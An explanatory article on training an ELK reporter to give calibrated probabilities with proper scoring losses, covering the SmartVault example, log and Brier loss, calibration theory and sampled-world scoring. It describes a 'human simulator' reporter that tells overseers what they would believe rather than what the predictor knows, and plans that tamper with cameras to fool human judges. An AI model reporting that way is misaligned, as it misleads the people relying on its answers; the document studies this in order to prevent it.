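# Training a reporter to give calibrated probabilities with proper scoring losses

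## What is a reporter, and why ask it for probabilities?

A reporter is a machine-learning model, or part of one, that answers questions in ordinary language about what another model, the predictor, has worked out about the world. The predictor learns to forecast observations such as camera footage. To forecast well, it may build an internal picture of the situation that holds far more than the forecast shows, and the reporter should put that picture into terms people can use. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave this problem its name and usual form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that looks for AI training methods that would hold up even in the worst case. They worried that a powerful system might act on basic facts about its own plans that its owners never learn.

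Training adjusts a model to lower a number called the loss. A reporter's loss depends on its answers, so the choice of loss determines which way of answering gives the lowest loss. Choosing the loss takes more care when the answers are probabilities.

### The SmartVault

The 2021 report's running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. Operating the actuators together is too complicated for a person, so an AI system does it. The predictor takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge how good the forecast outcomes seem, and another model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences to find one whose forecast looks good.

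But people judge the footage, and a plan that leaves a fake diamond on the pedestal, or makes the camera show false pictures, can produce the same footage as a plan that stops the thief. Nothing in the search favours the plan that stops the thief. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan could fool them all, and partly because the owners would then be in an arms race with their own security system.

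The predictor contains the missing information. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a thief has tampered with it, something in its computation must correspond to the tampering. This internal representation of what is going on is called the predictor's latent state, and it differs between the honest plan and the crooked one even when both produce the same footage.

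Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor works as a Bayes net, a graph of variables ("is the diamond in the room?", "what is the voltage on this wire?") in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The predictor fixes the variables for the actions and the earlier footage, computes a joint probability distribution over everything else, and uses that distribution to predict the later footage. The researchers do not expect a real neural network to be this simple, but they reason that a training method meant to work in the worst case has to work in a simple case too. The assumption also lets us define what a predictor "believes". It believes that tampering has a 30% chance if its distribution puts 30% of the weight on worlds with tampering.

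The reporter is a second output, or "head", on the same network as the predictor. It shares all the computation that works out the situation and adds a step that answers a question about it. Training this head requires examples with answers, and people cannot supply reliable answers in the hard cases. The obvious first strategy is to train on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault, its attempts at tampering are crude enough for anyone to notice, and people write down what happened. Each of these answers is a human label, which may be wrong. The hope is that a reporter trained on these labels will still answer truthfully in cases nobody can label, because the predictor has already worked out the situation and translating the result may be the natural way to answer.

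### Two reporters that agree in training

A direct translator is a reporter that converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. Suppose the predictor represents what occupies every point in space, while people think of the diamond as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's coordinates and picks the human description that fits.

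A human simulator extracts the actions and the footage from the predictor's latent state, infers what a person would conclude from them, and gives that conclusion as its answer. It doesn't use anything else the predictor has worked out.

The table compares both on one question, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Its last two rows follow the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which compares two worlds with identical footage.

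| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief carries the diamond off in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The vault stops the thief | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief hacks the camera undetectably and takes the diamond | Diamond | No | Yes |

The easy training cases all resemble the first two rows. There the two reporters give the same answers and so incur the same loss, and nothing in the labels determines which of them training will produce. They part only in the third row, which is the case the reporter was for. With a human simulator in place the search would once again favour plans that fool people. (If the labels contain mistakes the position is worse, because a human simulator reproduces the mistakes.)

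The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the work in *ARC's first technical report*, which describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies, such as taking labels from the person who planned the tampering, or penalising reporters that are complex or slow. They describe a situation in which each could fail, though they regard a few cases as unsettled. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible. ARC later named formalising "the presumption of independence" as an open problem central to its approach, though this is only distantly related to scoring answers.

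### Why a yes or no is too little

The answers in the table are unqualified because the predictor in those stories puts all its probability on one outcome. Often its probability will be split between outcomes, and an appendix to the 2021 report gives a numerical example. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Some plans include an innocuous-looking step, such as repeatedly accessing one memory location, which can corrupt neighbouring memory and so allow tampering with the camera. The predictor's distribution reflects this mechanism, giving tampering 49% and a successful defence 1% for plans with that step, so the diamond is predicted to look safe about half the time. A person can see the step but not its significance, and would give tampering and a successful defence about 1% each.

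The direct translator reports the predictor's probabilities, 49% for tampering and 1% for a diamond that is really safe. The human simulator takes the forecast that the diamond looks safe half the time and explains it as a person would. A person would consider tampering and a safe diamond equally likely explanations, so the human simulator reports about 25% for each.

If both reporters have to give whichever answer they rate more probable, both answer no when asked whether the diamond is safe. Both also answer no when asked whether anyone tampered with the camera, since 49% and 25% are each below a half. Their answers to these questions are identical, even though one reporter puts the chance of a safe diamond 25 times higher than the other does. Christiano and colleagues use the example to look for suspicious correlations between a reporter's answers, but it also shows how much information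 a yes or no can lose.

The diamond's owner has a more practical need for the probability. Suppose the diamond is worth $100,000 and a guard charges $2,000 to check on it in time to stop any theft. The guard is worth paying for whenever the chance of theft is above 2%. The expected loss is $1,000 at a 1% chance of theft, which is less than the guard's fee, and $10,000 at a 10% chance, which is more. A reporter limited to yes and no would output "the diamond will be safe" in both cases. The search procedure would have a similar problem, because it compares many plans and couldn't rank those that received the same answer.

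The owner's sum comes out right in the long run only if the stated probabilities match how often things happen. A reporter is calibrated if a fraction p of the cases to which it gives probability p turn out true. For example, the owner might ask, for each of 100 plans, whether the diamond will still be there the next day, and the reporter might answer 90% for 50 of the plans and 20% for the other 50. If the reporter is calibrated, the diamond survives in 45 of the first group and 10 of the second. If the diamond survives in only 35 of the first group, the reporter's "90%" meant 70% in practice, and an owner who trusted it expected to lose 5 diamonds in that group but lost 15.

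A reporter can be calibrated and still be useless for choosing between plans. In the calibrated version of the example, 55 of 100 diamonds survive, so a reporter that always answered 55% would be calibrated too. A good reporter also has to distinguish safe plans from unsafe ones as far as its information allows. Proper scoring losses, whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the believed one, reward both calibration and this ability to distinguish plans.

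Calibration also depends on which cases are counted. Suppose we add to the 100 plans another ten in which a thief has tampered undetectably, and a human simulator gives each of the ten diamonds a 90% chance of survival even though all of them are gone. Across all 110 plans, the diamond survives in only 45 of the 60 cases where the simulator gave 90%, or 75%. Someone who could check only the original 100 plans would still find the reporter calibrated.

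A direct translator isn't necessarily calibrated. It reports the predictor's probabilities, and calibration depends on whether those match how often things actually happen. If the predictor gives 90% to things that happen 70% of the time, a faithful translator will also report 90%.

### What the 2021 report says about scoring answers

Christiano and colleagues describe the reporter's training in short pseudocode. It draws a case from the data, consisting of the footage before, the actions, and the footage after. A person poses a question that they think has an unambiguous answer. The procedure then samples one latent state from the predictor's distribution, given all the footage including what came after, and the reporter produces an answer from the question and that sample. A function representing the person's judgment turns the answer into a loss. Christiano and colleagues require only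 that the loss is never negative and that good answers get a loss of zero. They give no formula or scoring rule, and they leave open what form an answer should take, how fast the loss should grow as answers get worse, and what counts as a good answer when the predictor's distribution leaves the answer uncertain.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" comes closest to this topic in an appendix on mistaken labels. It suggests a forgiving loss that compares the reporter's answer with a generated alternative. The loss is 1 if the reporter's answer is unambiguously worse and 0 otherwise. The appendix notes that this loss is a poor fit for probabilities. If the diamond stays in the room, a reporter that gave it a 10% chance of staying may not be unambiguously worse than one that gave it 90%, because an unlikely event may have happened. Most such answers would therefore get a loss of 0.

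Their solution is to represent uncertainty through sampling. Each sampled latent state describes one way the world might be, so the reporter can answer yes or no about that world, and the share of yeses over many samples serves as the probability. The loss then doesn't have to score a probability. This works if each sample settles the question. A predictor that tracks only what it needs to forecast footage may leave some questions open even within a sample, and the reporter would still have to guess at those. The prize results describe another difficulty, which the Alignment Research Center raised against a different proposal. A reporter could use the latent state only as a random seed for picking a world that a person would think possible given the footage. Its answers would vary from sample to sample just as an honest reporter's do, but the share of yeses would measure a person's uncertainty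 rather than the predictor's.

In a second appendix, reporters state probabilities outright. The world is the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that evolves by three fixed rules, and every question has the form "What's the probability that [location] contains [object] at [time]?" The latent state is a probability distribution over histories of the grid. The direct translator adds up the probability of the histories that contain the right pattern of cells. The human simulator adds up the probability a person would assign to those histories after seeing the observations. The appendix compares how complex and how slow the two reporters are, but it does not give a loss for their answers.

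The report's standard of success is also looser than calibration. A reporter fails if it gives an answer that the model unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. When the answers are estimates of a quantity, it fails only if the gap between them is large relative to the uncertainty. A reporter that always answered 75% when the predictor's distribution gave 70% would probably pass, but it would be miscalibrated if the predictor was right.

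The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest in early 2022, asked for strategies that make models answer "straightforward" questions honestly, meaning questions whose right answer is unambiguous and known to the model. This excludes questions the predictor is unsure about, and the announcement does not mention answers in the form of probabilities. The contest drew 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes. The write-up of the results mentions uncertainty several times, mostly that of the people who label or of a reporter that sees only part of the input. None of the proposals described there has the reporter state a probability and then scores it against what happened.

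Using a proper scoring loss thus adds something to ARC's set-up, and the addition does not fit perfectly. Suppose the predictor gives the diamond a 70% chance of being safe, the reporter answers 70%, and the diamond is safe. That answer was good by any ordinary standard, and ARC's condition would give it a loss of zero. A strictly proper loss must give it a loss above zero, because an answer of 100% would have scored better in this case.

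## Which losses reward a calibrated report?

Training averages the loss over many cases, so a loss favours honest probabilities if the honest answer has the lowest average loss. An exaggerated answer can still score better in a single case. For example, if a diamond has a 70% chance of being safe and turns out to be safe, an answer of 100% scores better than the honest 70%.

Let q be the believed probability of yes and p the probability that the reporter states. A loss function gives the report one number, L(p, yes), if the answer proves to be yes, and another, L(p, no), if it proves to be no. The expected loss is

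q × L(p, yes) + (1 − q) × L(p, no).

The loss is proper if, whatever q is, no report has a lower expected loss than p = q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. Strictness matters because a loss that gives every report the same value is also proper, but a reporter could learn nothing from it.

This applies even if the reporter has no beliefs in any rich sense. For training cases that the reporter cannot tell apart, q is the share labelled yes, and a strictly proper loss is lowest when the reporter states that share. If the labels are right, its answers on those cases are then calibrated.

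### Log loss and Brier loss

The Brier loss is (1 − p)² if the answer is yes and p² if it is no. Its expected value is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which multiplies out to

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero only at p = q. The Brier loss is therefore strictly proper.

The log loss is −ln p for a yes and −ln(1 − p) for a no, so its expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The slope of this expression as p changes is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). The denominator is positive, so the expected loss falls until p reaches q and rises from there on. That makes the log loss strictly proper as well. (If q is exactly 0 or 1, the expected loss reaches zero at the honest report and nowhere else.)

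Here are the expected losses for a believed chance of 0.7, including absolute error (the distance between the report and the outcome) for comparison.

| Stated probability | Log loss | Brier loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Exaggerating from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.04 to the Brier loss, which is the squared gap between the two numbers, 0.2². It adds 0.154 to the log loss. That difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

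q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.154.

These differences are the excess losses. The remaining 0.611 or 0.21 comes from the question's uncertainty, and no report can avoid it. Christiano and colleagues wanted good answers to have zero loss. The excess loss has that property, but it depends on q, so nobody can compute it from a single outcome.

Expected log loss and expected Brier loss are both lowest when the reporter reports its belief, but they rank other reports differently. For a belief of 0.7, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier loss, while expected log loss rises above its minimum by nearly twice as much for 0.9 as for 0.5.

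Absolute error isn't a proper loss. If the reporter believes the chance is 0.7 and reports p, the expected loss is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1. The best report is 1 for any belief above a half and 0 for any belief below it, so a reporter trained on absolute error would learn to give yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the same fault in forecasts of continuous quantities. If the score is the probability density that the forecast put on the value that occurred, a forecaster does better by concentrating the density around the most likely values than by stating what she believes.

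### Where proper losses come from

There are infinitely many proper losses, and one construction yields all of them. For a fixed report p, the expected loss is a straight line in q, the probability of yes, running from L(p, no) at q = 0 to L(p, yes) at q = 1. Let H(q) be the expected loss of the honest report, p = q. If the loss is proper, no other report has a lower expected loss, so H is the lower edge of all these lines. Such an edge is always concave, meaning that it never bends upwards, and the line for report p touches it at q = p.

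The construction also works in reverse. Take any concave curve H, draw its tangent at p, and read off the height of the tangent at the two ends:

L(p, yes) = H(p) + (1 − p)H′(p)

L(p, no) = H(p) − pH′(p)

A tangent to a concave curve is never below it, so no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one. If H is strictly concave, with no straight stretches, each tangent touches the curve at only one point and the loss is strictly proper. The excess expected loss of a report is the height of its tangent above the curve at q.

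Leonard Savage published this representation in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery stated it rigorously. Their theorem uses a convex function, where the version for losses uses a concave one, because they score forecasts with rewards to maximise. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the general characterisation for finite sets of outcomes to McCarthy in 1956 and credits the complete version to Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 journal article.

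The curve H(p) = p(1 − p) gives the Brier loss, and the Shannon entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), gives the log loss. A tent-shaped curve, the smaller of p and 1 − p, gives the zero-one loss, which is 0 if the outcome the report rated more likely happens and 1 if it doesn't. The tent has straight sides, so this loss is proper but not strictly proper. A reporter whose belief is 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.3 whether it reports 0.51 or 0.99. Training a reporter on whether its yes-or-no answer was right amounts to using this loss.

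A second representation of proper losses, which Gneiting and Raftery take from Mark Schervish's 1989 work, helps in choosing between them. The owner in the earlier example can pay a guard to prevent the theft of a diamond. The fee is a fraction c of the diamond's value, and the owner hires the guard whenever the stated chance of theft is above c. If the owner doesn't hire the guard and a thief comes, the avoidable cost is 1 − c of the diamond's value. If the owner hires the guard and no thief comes, it is c. Adding up these avoidable costs over all fees between 0 and 1, with some weight on each fee, gives a proper loss. Under mild continuity conditions, every proper loss has this form, apart from an added constant for each outcome.

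The Brier loss gives every fee the same weight. The log loss gives a fee of c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at a fee of 50% but 51 at the 2% fee of the earlier example. Stating 1% when the chance of theft is 10% raises the expected Brier loss by 0.0081, and so does stating 46% when the chance is 55%. The expected log loss rises by 0.144 in the first case and 0.016 in the second. The log loss better reflects how much these errors matter to an owner whose guard costs 2%. That owner would leave the diamond unguarded if told 1%, but would hire the guard if told either 46% or 55%.

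### Confident mistakes

The same weighting makes the log loss penalize confident mistakes heavily. If a reporter gives the diamond a 99% chance of being safe and it is gone, the log loss is 4.6. At 99.9% it is 6.9, at 99.9999% it is 13.8, and at 100% it is infinite. A single mistake at 100% makes the average loss over the training set infinite. The Brier loss for the same reports rises from 0.98 to 1, its maximum.

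The difference also affects how a network learns. A network that outputs a probability usually computes a logit t, which can be any number, and converts it with p = 1/(1 + e^−t). Training adjusts the logit in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to t. If the outcome y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, this slope is p − y for log loss and 2(p − y)p(1 − p) for Brier loss. When a reporter gives a 99.9% probability that a diamond is still there and it is gone, the slope is 0.999 for log loss and about 0.002 for Brier loss. Training with Brier loss therefore barely corrects the reporter when it is most wrong. Log loss corrects it strongly, which is a drawback when the reporter was right and the label was wrong.

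### Calibration is one part of the loss

A proper loss measures more than calibration. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the average Brier loss into three terms, for which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Sort the cases into groups by stated probability. Let group k hold a share w of all cases, with stated probability p and observed frequency f, and let b be the base rate, the frequency of yes over all cases. Then

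average Brier loss = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where reliability is the sum of w(p − f)² over the groups, resolution is the sum of w(f − b)², and uncertainty is b(1 − b). The name "reliability" is misleading, because the term measures miscalibration and a calibrated reporter scores zero on it. Resolution measures how far the groups differ from one another in what actually happens. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

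The 100 vault plans from the earlier example show the terms at work.

| Reporter | Diamonds that survive | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for 50 plans, 20% for 50 | 45 and 10 | 0 | 0.1225 | 0.2475 | 0.125 |
| 55% for all 100 plans | 55 | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| 90% for 50 plans, 20% for 50 | 35 and 10 | 0.02 | 0.0625 | 0.2475 | 0.205 |

The reporter that always states the base rate, 55%, is calibrated but nearly useless for choosing between plans. Its resolution is zero, and its loss is almost twice that of the calibrated reporter that separates the plans. Its loss is also higher than that of the overconfident reporter in the last row, where the base rate is 45% and always stating 45% would also give a loss of 0.2475. If training minimised calibration error alone, the base-rate reporter would already have a perfect score, but under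 the Brier loss it can still improve by telling safe plans from unsafe ones.

Siegert's derivation shows that the reliability term equals the fall in loss from replacing each stated probability with the frequency observed in its group. For the overconfident reporter, replacing 90% with 70% lowers the loss from 0.205 to 0.185. Zhu and Ebert, who work on the verification of weather forecasts, note that this kind of statistical correction can always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. For example, if a reporter gives every plan a 55% chance, changing that number to another does not help the owner distinguish safe plans from unsafe ones.

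*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to every proper score and proves that a better-informed forecaster improves its score through the resolution term. So even a calibrated reporter can lower its loss by drawing more of the relevant information from the predictor's latent state.

### When lower loss brings calibration

Properness describes the best report on a single question when the reporter can choose any probability. A network can produce only certain patterns of answers, and the optimiser may not find the best of them. Minimising a proper loss therefore may not give calibrated probabilities, though many practitioners assume it does. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that calibration can fail even for a very simple model trained to the lowest loss it can reach.

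Their counterexample uses logistic regression, which computes the logit as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, with a single input, x. Half the cases have label 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half have label 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1, where the two ranges overlap, both labels are equally common, so the correct probability is 50%. But logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest log loss climbs from about 19% to about 81% across the overlap. Where the model predicts 75%, the label is 1 only half the time. The model could instead predict 50% for every x, which would be perfectly calibrated, but this has a higher log loss because it ignores the regions where the label is certain.

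Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no post-processing lowers its expected loss. A post-processing is any rule that replaces each stated probability with another, such as "whenever the model gives 75%, state 50%". They consider the cases where the model states probability v and the frequency of yes among them. If that frequency is v, no replacement for v can lower the loss, because the loss is proper. If the frequency is not v, replacing v with it lowers the loss, because the loss is strictly proper. A model can meet this condition, as the base-rate reporter does, and still have a loss far above the best possible one.

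Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. It allows only gentle post-processings, in which the size of the adjustment changes no faster than the stated probability does. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error. To compute it, one multiplies each error (outcome minus stated probability) by a weight between −1 and 1 that depends gently on the stated probability, averages over all cases, and chooses the weights that make the average largest. For Brier loss,

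(smooth calibration error)² ≤ loss saved by the best gentle post-processing ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error.

If no gentle adjustment would reduce the loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar pair of bounds holds for log loss when the adjustments act on the logit.

A small smooth calibration error does not guarantee that a reporter's probabilities lead to good decisions. Suppose a reporter gives 49.9% to every diamond that survives and 50.1% to every diamond that is lost, in equal numbers. Its smooth calibration error is only about 0.0005, since both numbers are close to the overall frequency of 50%. Yet an owner who acts on whether the probability is above or below 50% gets every case wrong, and would get every case right if the two numbers were swapped. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) show in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*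 that examples this extreme exist however small the smooth calibration error is. They build on an earlier remedy, which is to add a little random noise to the probabilities before acting on them. With noise of up to five percentage points either way, the owner in the example would be right about half the time, as one would expect from reports near 50%.

Whether a trained network meets the condition depends on what it can compute. Błasiok and colleagues argue that a deep network can do a gentle post-processing with a few extra layers, so a network trained until its loss can't easily be reduced further should be close to calibrated. This argument is a heuristic, but they prove a version of it for training that minimises Brier loss plus a penalty of λ times the model's complexity. If the family of models includes every gentle post-processing of its members, and each post-processing adds at most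 1 to the complexity, the model that minimises this penalised loss has a smooth calibration error of at most √λ.

A reporter head that consists of one linear layer on the predictor's latent state, followed by the conversion to a probability, is a logistic regression, and it can fail as in the overlap example. A deeper head is less likely to fail this way. Another option is to correct the head's probabilities afterwards with a simple function fitted to labelled cases held out from training.

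The amount of data matters too, because calibration depends on the loss on new cases. Older image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly but were badly calibrated on new images, which Błasiok and colleagues attribute to the gap between training loss and test loss. A reporter trained on few human labels may be badly calibrated on new cases for the same reason.

Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, derive finite-data bounds for the common practice of adding λ times the model's squared norm to the average training loss. On the training data, the smooth calibration error is then at most √(λ + e), where e is how far the optimiser stopped short of the minimum. On new data, the bound gains two terms, one that grows with the flexibility of the model family and one that shrinks as the number of examples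 grows. The proof again requires a family that contains its own post-processings. Fujisawa and Futami checked this for kernel methods, which predict from the similarity between a new case and the training cases. One standard kernel meets the requirement when the input is a single number, as when a second model corrects the first model's probabilities. With several inputs, the kernel does not meet it and only slower guarantees remain, so the theory supports the correction step better than it supports training the reporter itself.

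Language models provide the largest test so far of the link between loss and calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and treated the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Their theory predicts calibration if the model was trained with log loss on the next word or word fragment and can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts to write. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment would reduce its loss. They have only partial proofs that training leaves no such adjustment, so they turned to experiments.

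In more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, nearly all the base models, which had been trained only with log loss, were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with under a billion parameters. Many models later trained to follow instructions were overconfident. In one family of three models, the base model and a version tuned further with log loss were better calibrated than a third version also trained with direct preference optimization. That method trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair, and its loss is not proper.

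Reasoning in writing before answering also disrupted calibration on the mathematics questions. The models trained only with log loss became underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but only slightly more common than the next. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted poor calibration in this setting, since a model can't predict its answer before working through the problem. A reporter that outputs one probability for yes in a single step doesn't have this problem, but one that reasons at length first might.

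## How should the loss treat cases where the predictor does not know?

Christiano and colleagues pointed out that if a diamond stayed in the room, having given it a 10% chance of staying need not be unambiguously worse than having given it 90%. In that single case, the 10% answer has the higher log loss, 2.30 against 0.11. But suppose the predictor is calibrated and its distribution put 10% on the diamond staying. Then nine in ten such diamonds disappear, and over many cases the 10% answer has an average loss of 0.33, while the 90% answer averages 2.08. Judging which answer was better therefore requires the average loss over many cases, because a single outcome can't settle it.

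### The loss an honest report cannot avoid

No reporter with only the predictor's information can achieve an average loss below 0.33 on those questions. Under log loss, this irreducible part equals the entropy of the belief, a standard measure of the uncertainty in a probability distribution. Under Brier loss, it equals q(1 − q), where q is the believed probability of yes.

| Believed probability | Irreducible log loss | Irreducible Brier loss |
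|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.056 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

We can therefore learn little about a reporter's honesty from its loss unless we know how uncertain the questions were. A reporter that states 90% whenever the predictor believes 99% misreports every time, yet its expected log loss is only 0.13, compared with 0.69 for a reporter that faithfully passes on beliefs of 50%. Comparing two reporters on the same questions avoids this problem, because both have the same irreducible loss and differ only in excess loss.

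With a single reporter, we can't subtract the irreducible part of the loss because we don't know how large it is. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow et al., 2024) makes this point about generative models in general. A falling log loss shows that a model is getting closer to the true probabilities, but not how far it still is from them. The paper adds that if each training question comes with only one answer, this distance is generally impossible to determine without assumptions about the process that produced the answers.

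Discarding the cases that cause the irreducible loss would ruin calibration. Suppose an honest reporter gives each of 100 diamonds a 90% chance of being safe. About ten will be lost, and those ten cases will have the highest losses. If they are discarded, every remaining label is "safe", and a reporter that states 100% gets the lowest loss. As a defence against labelling mistakes, Christiano and colleagues suggest rechecking or throwing out the few training cases that have an outsized influence on which reporter training produces. If high loss were the criterion, throwing cases out would cause this problem, but rechecking their labels would not.

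The reporter also should not be allowed to answer "don't know" for a fixed loss, because a stated probability already expresses how unsure the predictor is, and a separate answer for uncertainty only loses information. If "don't know" had a fixed Brier loss of 0.09, it would have the lowest expected loss for every belief between 10% and 90%. The reporter would then give the same answer for a plan with a 15% chance of theft as for one with an 85% chance, and the search procedure could no longer rank the first above the second.

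### One belief or one sampled world

One of the two ways to get a probability from the reporter is the one-belief design, in which the reporter reads the predictor's whole distribution and outputs one number, which the loss compares with the label. The Game of Life reporters do this by adding up the probabilities of the matching histories. For a predictor that forecasts video, there are too many possible worlds to list, so the reporter would have to work from the activations that encode the distribution and learn some shortcut for the addition.

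The sampled-world design comes from the appendix on generative modelling in the 2021 report. Its pseudocode makes the predictor a variational autoencoder, a kind of network that explains its observations by a list of hidden numbers. This list is the latent state, and each setting of it describes one way the world might be. The predictor has three parts:

1. The forecast part reads the earlier footage and the actions, and outputs a probability distribution over latent states.
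2. The hindsight part reads the later footage as well, and outputs a second distribution, which represents what the predictor thinks actually happened.
3. The observation part takes one latent state and outputs a probability distribution over the later footage.

The predictor's training loss has two terms. One measures how far apart the forecast and hindsight distributions are. The other is the log loss on the later footage, given a sampled latent state. (The printed pseudocode samples this state from the forecast distribution, which looks like a slip. The hindsight part would then affect only the first term, and could bring it to zero by copying the forecast and ignoring the later footage. The standard method samples from the hindsight distribution.)

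The reporter trains on one latent state per question, sampled from the hindsight distribution. To get a probability for a plan that nobody has carried out, we can instead sample many latent states from the forecast distribution and take the fraction for which the reporter answers yes. Christiano and colleagues count answers similarly in separate pseudocode that checks whether a reporter's answers are plausible as a whole.

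The reporter's task is simpler in the sampled-world design because it only has to recognise a diamond in a fully described world, while the one-belief reporter also has to combine probabilities. But sampled answers are easy to score wrongly.

### Scoring sampled answers

Suppose a calibrated predictor gives the diamond a probability q = 0.3 of being safe. We sample a world from its forecast, the reporter correctly answers whether the diamond is safe in that world, and we score the answer against what really happened. The sampled world and the real one are independent draws with the same odds, so they disagree about the diamond with probability 2q(1 − q), or 0.42. A wrong yes or no has a Brier loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, so the expected loss is also 0.42. A reporter that states the 30% probability instead has an expected loss of q(1 − q), or 0.21. Both reporters translate perfectly,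 so sampling alone doubles the loss.

This way of scoring also stops rewarding honest answers. Let p be the share of sampled worlds for which the reporter answers yes. The expected loss is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which is the absolute error from the previous section. For q = 0.3 it equals 0.3 + 0.4p, which is lowest, at 0.3, when p = 0. Training would therefore favor a reporter that always answers no over the correct translator. Log loss does not fix this, because it gives an infinite loss to an unqualified yes or no that is wrong.

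Averaging before scoring repairs most of the damage. If the reporter answers about k independently sampled worlds and we score the share of yeses, that share varies around q with a variance of q(1 − q)/k. The variance adds to the loss, which becomes

q(1 − q) + q(1 − q)/k = q(1 − q)(1 + 1/k).

| What we score, for a belief of 30% | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|
| A stated probability of 30% | 0.21 |
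| A correct answer about one sampled world | 0.42 |
| "No" for every sampled world | 0.30 |
| Share of correct yeses over 10 sampled worlds | 0.231 |
| Share of correct yeses over 100 sampled worlds | 0.212 |

With ten samples, the predictor still has a slight incentive to exaggerate, because the share of yes answers varies less when it is nearer to 0 or 1. A predictor that believes the probability is 30% minimizes its expected loss by answering yes about 28% of the time. Log loss needs a further precaution because it is infinite if all ten answers agree and the outcome differs, which happens in nearly 1% of cases for a belief of 30%. Adding one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to the ten answers keeps it finite. The expected log loss is then 0.649, compared with 0.611 for stating 30% outright.

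An exact remedy needs only two sampled worlds. The loss is 1 if the reporter's answers about both are wrong, and 0 otherwise. If q is the believed probability of yes and p is the reporter's probability of answering yes, both answers are wrong with probability q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is the expected Brier loss of stating p, so it is lowest when p equals q, and the reporter never has to produce a number.

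Another option, having the reporter state a probability about each sampled world, fails if the reporter sees only that world. Suppose half of all plans have a 90% chance of keeping the diamond safe and the other half have a 10% chance. If the sampled world contains a safe diamond, the plan is probably one of the good ones, and the real diamond is safe with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A proper loss would therefore train the reporter to answer 82% about a world with a safe diamond and 18% about a world without one. For a good plan, these answers average 76% over many samples, although the true chance is 90%, because the average counts the uncertainty twice, once in the sampling and once in the reporter's answers.

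### Before and after the footage

Training on hindsight samples avoids most of these problems. Suppose the forecast gave the diamond a 30% chance of staying safe, and later footage shows the vault catching the thief. In most worlds in the forecast distribution, the thief still gets away, so a correct answer about one of them would contradict the label, which records what people saw. The hindsight distribution contains hardly any such worlds, so a correct answer about a sample from it nearly always matches the label.

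This also explains why people in the pseudocode ask only questions they think have an unambiguous answer. If the predictor's hindsight belief is 99%, a correct translator scored against a single sampled answer has an expected Brier loss of about 0.02. If the footage doesn't settle the question, the expected loss can be as high as 0.5.

The footage can greatly change the probability the predictor gives to tampering. In the robber example from the 2021 report, the forecast before the footage gives tampering a 49% chance and the diamond a 50% chance of looking safe. If the camera then shows a diamond, the probability of tampering rises to 98%. If it shows an empty pedestal, the probability falls to about zero. On average, the irreducible Brier loss drops from 0.25 to 0.01. But a person who sees the diamond on camera still can't tell tampering from a successful defence, so the question would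 be left out of the training data, even though the predictor could answer it almost with certainty.

In this scheme the reporter learns to translate, and the probabilities come from the predictor's forecast. The reporter's training doesn't correct those probabilities, so any overconfidence in the predictor carries over to the share of yes answers.

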